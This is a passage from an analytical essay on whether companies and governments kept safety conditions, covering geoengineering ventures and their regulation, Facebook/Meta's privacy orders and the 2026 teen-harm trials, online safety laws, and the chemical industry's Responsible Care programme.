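Planktos, an American company run by Russ George, planned in 2007 to put up to 100 tonnes of iron into the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands. It wanted to sell credits for the carbon that the resulting plankton absorbed, so it would profit from a favourable result. *Vested Interests and Geoengineering Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses how such a stake can push research in a direction that is bad for society. After protests from environmental groups and warnings from governments, Planktos ran short of money and dropped the plan in early 2008.

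That October the parties to the London Convention and its newer Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, agreed in a non-binding resolution that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. In July 2012 a company owned by the village of Old Massett, on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific, with George as its chief scientist. The villagers had voted to pay for the project, which they hoped would bring back salmon and earn money from carbon credits. But nobody had consulted the other communities and countries that fish there, and no independent body had assessed the plan. Canadian officials investigated and searched the company's offices.

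A year later the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rule binding. It would bar ocean fertilisation except for research that a government had assessed and permitted, and would let the parties regulate other kinds of marine geoengineering. It takes effect only when two-thirds of the more than fifty parties have accepted it. About half a dozen had done so after ten years, and it is still not in force. The governments responded sensibly to Planktos and Haida Gwaii, but most of them have not accepted the amendment.

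### Companies that did not sign up

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, a co-founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Baja California. He had no permission from the Mexican government and no instruments to show whether the gas reached the stratosphere. In January 2023 Mexico said it would prohibit such experiments. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where the law on weather modification requires a company to report a release but not to get a permit.

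Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits", originally for $10 each. It claims that one gram of sulphur dioxide cancels a year's warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Even Crutzen's smaller scheme, which would offset only the warming from cleaner air, would take at least two trillion grams a year, so the launches have no measurable effect. But they are deployment in the sense that the company sells cooling rather than knowledge, and it began without independent assessment or a regulator's approval. It may not last much longer. In December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

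Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is more serious. It has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles, which it hopes to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The sum is about what the National Academies wanted the US government to spend over two to four years. The company has said it would take part in deployment only under rules set by governments, which is close to the fifth Oxford Principle.

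Stardust meets the conditions on openness and private control less well. In 2025 it was keeping the composition of its particle secret while it sought a patent, though it promised to publish its results. Investors may reasonably want a patent before they pay for years of research, but if governments came to depend on the particle, one company would control something that affects everybody's climate. The National Academies said in 2021 that commercial research might stop researchers in the field from sharing data.

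Neither company broke a promise, since neither had accepted the scientists' conditions. But the people who were willing to stop have done so, and people who answer mainly to investors are doing a growing share of the work. Nature's *A charter for geoengineering* (2012), published within days of the SPICE cancellation, called for a robust governance framework. If governments had written one then, it could have covered the companies too.

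### Britain tries again

In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of risky research, named 21 projects in a £57 million programme on cooling the climate. Five of them included outdoor experiments. One team would pump seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it, and others would spray seawater to brighten clouds. Another would send up tiny amounts of mineral dust in a balloon's payload, expose them to the stratosphere while keeping them inside it, and bring them back down.

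ARIA attached conditions similar to those SPICE had faced. It would fund outdoor tests only if researchers could not answer the question with models or laboratory work, and the tests had to be small, short and reversible. Researchers also had to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people first. A committee chaired by the climate scientist Piers Forster advises on the programme. These conditions are better than SPICE's because the researchers know what they must do to proceed. Their main weakness is that ARIA both pays for the research and chooses who oversees it. Parliament also exempted ARIA from Britain's freedom of information law, so outsiders depend on what the agency decides to publish.

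Some American states have imposed bans instead of conditions. Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter sunlight or the weather in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Offenders in Florida can face up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Some supporters of the bans believe that aircraft trails are a secret spraying programme. Unlike the conditions in the table, the bans make no exception for releases shown to be safe, and they can stop a university's harmless test as well as a company's launch.

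### Does hearing about geoengineering weaken support for emissions cuts?

Critics have long worried that people will do less to cut emissions if they think technology can cool the planet. Economists call this a *moral hazard*. Several research groups have looked for it, and most have found little sign of it among the public.

*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, reports an experiment in which more than 650 people in Germany could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about putting particles in the stratosphere spent more than those who had not. The data suggest that people found the idea threatening, so the effect might disappear if research made the method seem safer.

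Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a larger test in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), with 2,284 Americans. One group read about reflecting sunlight, another about climate change in general and a third about an unrelated topic. The researchers measured donations to climate charities from money the participants had earned, clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to cut emissions. Reading about reflecting sunlight made no significant difference, and the study was large enough to rule out a substantial effect.

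The evidence is less comforting for methods that remove carbon dioxide, such as ocean fertilisation. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai and colleagues surveyed 984 Americans and found that reading about some of these methods made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. The researchers did not test ocean fertilisation.

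Politicians may also misjudge the public. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Andrews, Delton and Kline let one player in each group decide whether to use geoengineering, while the others decided how much to pay towards preventing a simulated disaster. The others kept paying even when that player used it. But the players who controlled geoengineering expected the others to stop, and often didn't use it even though it would have left everyone better off.

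These experiments suggest that a news story about geoengineering is unlikely to turn ordinary people against emissions cuts. They can't show what an oil company or a finance minister would do with a cheap alternative after twenty years of favourable research. Crutzen's condition was about climate policy, which nobody can test in a controlled experiment.

### Have emissions cuts come first?

Supporters still state the condition. In September 2026, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) presented a programme of 45 research activities and repeated that reflecting sunlight is no substitute for cutting emissions. But global fossil fuel emissions have risen by more than a fifth since Crutzen's essay, and nobody has proposed stopping the research for that reason.

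That is consistent with most of the published conditions, which ask for emissions cuts alongside research rather than before it. It also shows that the condition works as advice to governments and does little to restrain anyone. When governments fail to cut emissions, the case for geoengineering gets stronger, so supporters have no reason to withdraw. Crutzen already argued for research because attempts to cut emissions had been "grossly unsuccessful". In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised it, justified the interest by saying that the world had passed every reasonable threshold for relying on existing policies, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

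### Too permissive or too strict?

Some critics think any organised research makes deployment more likely. Hundreds of academics have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, launched in 2022, which asks governments not to fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents. The signatories doubt that the world's governments could ever control the technology fairly. A research programme also creates experts, companies and officials with an interest in continuing it, a danger that Rayner and colleagues recognised.

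Attitudes to geoengineering have changed. O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*, quotes the climate scientist Jessica Wan as saying that it was "pretty taboo for a long time". By September 2026 a leading scientist was telling an audience in New York that it deserved to be a serious option, according to *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). Growing support does not by itself show that supporters have broken their conditions, because people should become more favourable if research shows that a risk is smaller than they feared. Research can also make people less favourable, as LOHAFEX did when it gave scientists less reason to expect much from iron fertilisation.

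Supporters of experiments complain that opponents keep making the standards stricter. SPICE would have sprayed water, and the first SCoPEx flight would have released nothing, yet neither went ahead. The Royal Society had asked for a *de minimis* standard, a size below which an experiment would need no special regulation. Governments had not adopted one when the two teams planned their tests, so the teams could not show that the tests were small enough. The National Academies accepted that badly designed permit rules can create undue barriers to research.

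I would side with the supporters on small experiments if physical harm were the only concern, but the Saami Council and many of SPICE's critics objected to where the research was leading. Keeping a release small does not answer that objection, and a scientist cannot answer it alone. Allowing tiny tests under a fixed limit, while requiring wider consent for anything that could cool even a region, would meet much of both sides' complaints. It would not satisfy people who reject the technology altogether, who have never offered conditional support.

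### Conditions that nobody has tested

No government or company has tried to cool the planet on a large scale, so the requirements for prior governance, proven net advantages and an exit strategy remain untested. There is still no international body to judge whether they have been met. In 2019 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission a study of geoengineering and ways to govern it, but withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree.

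A lone billionaire is probably not the main threat to these conditions. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports one researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. A government could more easily afford to geoengineer. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while regulation lags.

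Crutzen suggested that governments might need the method if the planet warmed by more than 2°C, or by more than 0.2°C a decade. The second threshold may already have been passed. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) puts human-caused warming at about 0.27°C a decade. A government under pressure from heatwaves and failed harvests could truthfully say that the emergency had come, and might not wait for proof of net advantages or for a treaty.

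Stopping would then be difficult. Crutzen thought it an advantage that operators could end the scheme at short notice and that the air would clear within a few years. But if carbon dioxide had kept building up, the warming that the particles had prevented would follow very quickly. Rayner and colleagues call this the *termination effect*. If the particles were cancelling the full effect of doubled carbon dioxide and turned out to be ruining the monsoon, governments would have to choose between continuing that damage and allowing decades of warming within a few years. An exit strategy therefore has to include emissions cuts from the start, because delaying them makes stopping more dangerous.

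## Did social media companies keep their promises on privacy, children and content?

Governments set most of their conditions for social media after people were already using it, whereas they can still set conditions for cooling the planet before anyone tries it. Nobody needed a licence to open a social network, and no regulator asked Mark Zuckerberg for proof of safety when he launched Facebook at Harvard in 2004. By October 2012 it had a billion users. Governments therefore probably never gave social media the kind of conditional support that the Atomic Energy Commission gave the Lagoona Beach reactor.

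Social media companies usually made promises when a scandal, a merger or a lawsuit gave them something to lose. Regulators could enforce some of these promises, but the companies risked only their reputations if they broke the others.

### What Section 230 gave the platforms

In the early 1990s, American courts treated online services differently depending on whether they moderated what their users posted. CompuServe, which did not review posts, escaped a libel suit in 1991. Prodigy removed offensive messages and advertised itself as a family service. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that this made Prodigy a publisher, which could be held liable for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. A company could therefore protect itself by not moderating at all.

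Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to remove this penalty. Under its first main provision, nobody may treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright still apply, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

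Cox and Wyden expected companies to use this freedom to clean up their services. The provision's heading refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking of offensive material. Wyden has described the law as a shield against lawsuits and a sword for removing bad content. He later complained that companies had used the shield and neglected the sword.

But Congress did not require websites to remove objectionable material in order to keep their protection from lawsuits over users' posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that America Online kept its protection even though a man had told it about false posts that were bringing him death threats. By contrast, a copyright law that Congress passed in 1998 protects a website only if it takes down infringing material when the owner complains. The only duty Section 230 itself now imposes is to tell new customers that parental controls are available.

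The expectation that companies would moderate therefore came with no definition of failure, no one to judge it and no penalty, so a company that moderated badly broke no condition. Defenders of the law argue that a condition would have made things worse, because companies would have deleted disputed posts rather than pay to find out whether they were true. The large platforms also did moderate, and eventually employed or contracted tens of thousands of people to do it, largely because advertisers and most users dislike offensive content.

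### Facebook's privacy order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it can hold an American company to a privacy promise even if no law required the promise. In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of eight deceptions. One charge was that Facebook had made public some information, such as lists of friends, that users had chosen to hide. Facebook settled without admitting the charges, and the order became final in August 2012. It banned Facebook from misrepresenting how it shared data and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme, which an outside firm would assess every two years for 20 years. The FTC had no power to fine Facebook for the original deceptions, but it could seek heavy penalties if Facebook broke the order.

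The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook began breaking the order within months. Even if a user shared posts only with friends, Facebook could pass their data to any app a friend installed, unless the user found a separate settings page and opted out. Facebook briefly explained this on its main privacy page, but removed the explanation four months after the order became final. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop the sharing, but told developers of existing apps that they had another year. According to the FTC, some of the sharing continued until at least June 2018. Facebook also policed developers inconsistently, and often considered whether it was making money from them.

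One of those apps was a personality quiz by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan. About 270,000 people installed it, which gave Kogan data on up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. When newspapers exposed this in March 2018, Facebook denied breaking the order and said it had respected people's privacy settings. The accounting firm PwC, which Facebook paid for the outside assessments, had found Facebook's privacy controls effective.

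In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere and about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The new order also addressed some weaknesses in the old one. The assessor may no longer rely mainly on what managers say, and Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying and faces civil and criminal penalties if he does so falsely. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and Zuckerberg promised major structural changes.

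The FTC's commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who voted against it, objected that it did not change Facebook's business model and protected its executives from liability. Consumer Reports (2019) also doubted that it would make a real difference and wanted Congress to give the FTC more power. Facebook's shares had risen on the day news of the sum leaked. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had also broken the new order, and proposed barring it from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta called this "a political stunt".

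Facebook did not honour the 2012 condition. The FTC applied the sanction and made the condition stricter, but this took seven years, and the paid assessor had noticed little wrong.

### WhatsApp's assurances

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion. Jan Koum, a WhatsApp co-founder, told users that "nothing" would change for them and that no advertisements would interrupt their communication. In April an FTC official warned both companies that breaking WhatsApp's privacy promises could count as deception and breach the 2012 order.

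The European Commission also had to approve the purchase, and it asked whether Facebook could match people's WhatsApp accounts to their Facebook accounts. Facebook said it could not do this reliably and automatically. The Commission approved the deal that October without conditions.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having their data used for advertising, but they could not opt out of the sharing itself. The European Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that WhatsApp and Facebook accounts could be matched, and in May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million. Facebook said its errors had not been intentional. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, told Forbes in 2018 that he had been coached to tell regulators that combining the data would be very difficult.

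The fine was well under 1 per cent of the purchase price, and the Commission imposed it for the misleading answer, not for sharing data. The purchase stood because in 2014 the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had found no serious harm to competition. European privacy regulators achieved more in late 2016, when their pressure led WhatsApp to pause sharing data for advertising.

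WhatsApp made its assurance about data while regulators could still block its sale to Facebook, and dropped it two and a half years later, when the sale would have been very hard to undo. It has kept other promises better. Since 2016 it has encrypted messages so that neither WhatsApp nor Facebook can read them in transit, and when it introduced advertisements in 2025 it put them in a separate tab from people's chats.

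### The under-13 rule

Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, a company must get a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The law applies if a service is aimed at children or if the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. Getting parents' consent is slow and expensive, so the large social networks banned under-13s in their terms and asked new users for a date of birth. If a ten-year-old entered a false year, the company had no actual knowledge of the child's age. A company that checked ages more closely might learn that a user was under 13, and the law would then apply.

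Many children lied about their age to use social media. In 2023 the US surgeon general reported that nearly 40 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 used it. The same year, state attorneys general alleged that Meta had received over 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram since 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. Meta replied that it removes such accounts when it identifies them, and that checking ages online is difficult for the whole industry. It would prefer app stores to check ages.

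The rule was easier to enforce when a company had shown that it knew children used its service. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and New York that YouTube had collected children's data illegally. YouTube had boasted to toy makers about its popularity with young children, but told an advertising company that it had no users under 13 and did not need to comply with the rule.

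The law can also hinder a company that tries to do better. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which decided a case against Meta, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that the legal limits on using children's data made it harder for Meta to train software to recognise children. The FTC had said early in 2026 that it would not enforce the law against some companies that collected data only to check ages, but Biedscheid noted that the agency could change its position.

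Companies that asked users for a birthday mostly met the legal condition as Congress had written it. Congress set a weak test for when the law applied, and the companies had an incentive to leave it weak. Their own terms exclude all children under 13, but they have never come close to keeping that promise.

### Letting users vote

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it keep users' material for ever. After protests it restored the old terms and promised to hold a vote on any future change if more than 7,000 people commented on the proposal. The result would be binding if at least 30 per cent of active users took part.

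In June 2012 Facebook held a vote on a new privacy policy. About 87 per cent of voters opposed it, but only 342,632 people had voted, roughly 0.04 per cent of users, so Facebook adopted the policy anyway. That December it held a vote on whether to end these votes. About 669,000 people took part and 88 per cent wanted to keep them, but a binding result would have needed some 300 million voters. Facebook abolished the system, saying that it had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality.

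Facebook followed its own rules throughout. Its promise to obey a binding vote was *untested* because no vote came near the threshold Facebook had set, and Facebook then *dropped* the promise.

### Fact-checkers and researchers

After the 2016 election, critics blamed Facebook for spreading false news. That December it began working with outside fact-checkers, including the Associated Press and PolitiFact. When they rated a post false, Facebook labelled it and showed it to fewer people.

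On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Users would instead write "community notes", which appear under a post if people who usually disagree find them helpful. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. The fact-checkers replied that Meta had decided what to do with the posts they rated.

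Fact-checkers' warning labels seem to have worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers, as many conservatives did. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Martel and Rand reported that, in experiments with more than 14,000 Americans, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 per cent overall and by about 13 per cent among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. Community notes can also help, though on X, which introduced them, they often appear after most people have seen the post. Meta might have good reasons to prefer community notes, but it did not point to evidence that the labels had failed, so it *dropped* this commitment rather than revising it.

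Facebook's record with researchers is mixed. In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story, it promised academics a huge dataset on the links people shared. It took almost two years to deliver, mainly because of privacy concerns. In 2021 researchers learned that the data left out about half of Facebook's American users. The company apologised for what it called an error.

In August 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with the help of volunteers. Facebook said it had acted in line with its FTC privacy order, but an FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent good-faith research. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading. Meta said the replacement contained more complete data, but far fewer journalists could get access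 to it.

Facebook let 17 academics study its effects on the 2020 election and could not veto what they published. Michael Wagner, whom it paid to observe the project, thought their work was rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the company had decided which data existed and who could see them.

### What Meta's own researchers found

In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. That September The Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving. Facebook's researchers had written in 2019 that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

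Facebook replied that the figure applied to girls who already had such problems, and that some of the studies involved only about 40 people. For each of 11 other difficulties, including loneliness, more of the teenage girls who struggled with it said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This is a fair correction. The surveys recorded what teenagers believed Instagram did to them, which is equally weak evidence of harm and of benefit.

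More documents came out in the New Mexico case. An internal report from 2018 described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". Staff tests in June 2019 found that teenagers held 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who appeared to be seeking sexual contact with children. A presentation from 2022 put the share of teenage users who showed signs of problematic use in a single week at 18.3 per cent.

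Meta's staff also ran an experiment in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project, according to court filings that became public in 2025. Meta said the method was flawed, because people who already thought Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it. This is a real weakness that most such experiments share, but Meta could have responded to it by running a better study.

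### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Psychologists often measure the link between screen time and well-being with a correlation, r. Its square is the share of the differences between people that the link can account for. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 teenagers and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being:

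r² = 0.004, so r ≈ 0.06

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt objected that this lumped social media with television, and girls with boys. For girls' social media use alone, they and their colleagues found correlations closer to 0.2, which would account for about 4 per cent of the variation. Neither figure shows what causes what, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

Economists have found ways round that problem. Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare colleges that had it with those still waiting. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between students. Another team, led by Hunt Allcott, paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six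 weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram benefit was concentrated among women under 25.

These effects would be hard to notice in any one person, but they can matter across a population. Suppose mental health follows a bell curve and the worst-off 10 per cent count as depressed. If everyone's mental health worsens by 0.09 standard deviations, the share who count as depressed rises to about 11.7 per cent. About one in seven of those cases would not have occurred without the decline.

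Neither study included children, the subject of the fiercest public argument. The students were also using a very early version of Facebook, without today's recommendation software. In late 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. That same year the surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, wrote that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for them.

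These statements are compatible, because the committee looked for proof that social media was harmful and Murthy looked for proof that it was safe. Social media companies benefited from weak evidence because, unlike the owners of nuclear reactors, they never had to give regulators reasonable assurance of safety before operating.

### The trials of 2026

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over harm to young people. To get around Section 230, most plaintiffs challenge how the companies designed their products rather than what users posted. The first big cases reached a result in 2026.

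| Case | Who sued whom | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March | A young woman known as Kaley, against Meta and YouTube | Jury found both companies negligent | $6 million |
| New Mexico, March and August | The state, against Meta | Jury verdict, then a judge's order | $942 million |
| Breathitt County, Kentucky, May | A school district, against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube | Settled | Not disclosed |
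| Oakland, California, August | State attorneys general, against Meta | Settled during the trial | Up to $17.1 billion |
| Texas, August | The state, against Meta | Settled separately | More than $1 billion |

Kaley had used social media compulsively from early childhood. The jury blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety and made Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing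 jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about risks to children, including sexual exploitation. A jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Newsday (2026) reports that Meta said it worked hard to keep people safe and would appeal. Judge Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury and ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term that also covers a factory polluting a town's air.

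Zachary Ward, a health scientist testifying for the state, estimated that 21 per cent of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media, but Meta's experts said that no study had definitively established that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found the Meta experts' approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including the testimony of doctors and teachers.

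A court can reasonably do this, because it must decide on the available evidence and need not wait for scientific proof. Ward's estimate also fits loosely with the economists' results, since small average effects can produce many extra cases. But the estimate relied partly on a single survey from 2023. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but such data cannot fully distinguish teenagers made unhappy by social media from those who were already unhappy when they turned to it.

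Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment, on top of the jury's penalty. The state had wanted a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years and reduced the sum because other companies shared the blame. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) compares the $942 million total, roughly six days of profit for Meta, with the company's 2025 profit of about $60 billion.

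He also told Meta to limit New Mexico's under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, hide "like" counts from them by default, and stop most notifications at night and during school. He did not restrict endless scrolling, autoplay or recommendation software, although he had found that they made the apps hard to stop using. Restricting them would probably conflict with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. It might also send teenagers to Meta's rivals, over which he had no power. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, since one company could once have left these features out, but they had become standard across the industry.

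The largest case went to trial in Oakland in mid-August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first among 29 states with claims against Meta (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). Meta settled within ten days, denying the allegations. The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). It will generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m.

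Meta must also be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart, with set levels of accuracy, within a year. An independent auditor will have access to its staff, systems and raw data. This is a much stronger check than Facebook faced under the 2012 privacy order, because Meta and the states must agree on the auditor, who can take concerns directly to the states. But the public will probably not see the auditor's reports, and most of the recommendations are not binding. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also quotes critics who say the deal relies heavily on parents and does not address endless scrolling.

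Meta owes about $5 billion of the money only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar rules and take on comparable payments, in which case it must also tighten its own time limits. Within hours of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections. It had a commercial reason to do so, because if only one company limits teenagers' time on its apps, it loses that time to competitors. But if the rivals refuse, Meta avoids both the payment and the stricter limits.

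The settlement, which the judge signed on 26 August, gave Meta six months to change its products (PPC Land, 2026), so most of its conditions were still untested in early December. Lawsuits by families and about 1,200 school districts continue, and the threat of litigation has already had some effect. Biedscheid observed that Meta had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the New Mexico case.

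### Safety laws and age limits

Since 2000, European Union law has protected websites from liability for illegal material they host, on the condition that they remove it promptly once they know about it. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept that rule and added duties for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. These platforms must carry out a yearly assessment of the risks they create, including risks to children, take steps to reduce those risks, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

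The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025. It ordered X to pay €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that had once shown an account was genuine. X's owner, Elon Musk, rejected the decision, and American officials called it an attack on American companies.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives similar powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Since July 2025 platforms have had to use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and from posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. X said the law's broad reach threatened free speech.

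The British Act also turns one kind of voluntary commitment into a legal duty. If a company uses a measure to keep out children below a certain age, it must describe the measure in its terms and apply it consistently. That should make it harder for companies to ban under-13s without enforcing the ban, but it also gives them a reason to describe their measures modestly.

Australia has gone further. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, even if their parents approve. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million. By mid-January platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian government, though that figure does not show how many children had opened new ones. Meta complied, but warned that the ban would cut teenagers off from their friends and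 push them towards less regulated sites. The law applies even if a company does not actually know that a user is under 16, so a company that simply accepts a false date of birth can now be fined.

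## How well do safety promises hold in other industries?

Historians know a great deal about nuclear power, recombinant DNA and social media because people fought over them. They rarely write about a factory that fitted a filter as promised. A record built from famous cases can therefore make broken conditions look more common than they are.

Suppose companies make 1,000 safety promises and keep 900. If half of the broken promises become well known but only 2 per cent of the kept ones do, the well-known cases will be 50 broken promises and 18 kept ones. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that companies break about three in four promises, when in this example they break one in ten.

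A count of breaches can also be too low, because some never come to light. Until Jesse Gelsinger died, NIH did not know that gene therapy researchers had failed to report hundreds of serious events promptly.

A better method is to study every company in an industry, including the unremarkable ones, and compare those that made a promise with those that did not. This also helps account for pollution cuts that a company might have made anyway because of a new law or cheaper equipment. Researchers have repeatedly made this comparison for the American chemical industry.

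### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans already distrusted the chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable view of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

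Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and dealing with neighbours. The codes set no level of emissions. The business scholars King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company judged its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

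King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because federal law made plants above a certain size report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. But a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so they first weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity:

E = Σ (w × e)

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical the plant released in a year, and w is 1 divided by the number of pounds a company could spill before it had to notify the authorities. That threshold was one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

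Large plants also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant with the same number of workers in the same narrow branch of the industry would normally emit, and called this E\*. A plant's *relative emissions* were the difference, E − E\*, put on a common scale. They averaged relative emissions across each firm's plants and measured how much the average fell from one year to the next.

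King and Lenox found that firms in Responsible Care tended to pollute more than others of the same size and sector, and improved more slowly. They found no significant difference when they compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The second test was weak because few firms changed their status, but neither test gave any sign that the programme had helped.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. A member could truthfully have announced large cuts, and only the comparison with non-members shows that crediting them to Responsible Care would have been misleading. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might still have helped by directing public attention to the firms outside it.

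### Did the result hold up?

King and Lenox acknowledged that members may have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also objected that King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from production figures that companies reported unreliably. They added that King and Lenox had no good way to tell whether the programme made firms improve slowly or attracted firms that found it hard to improve.

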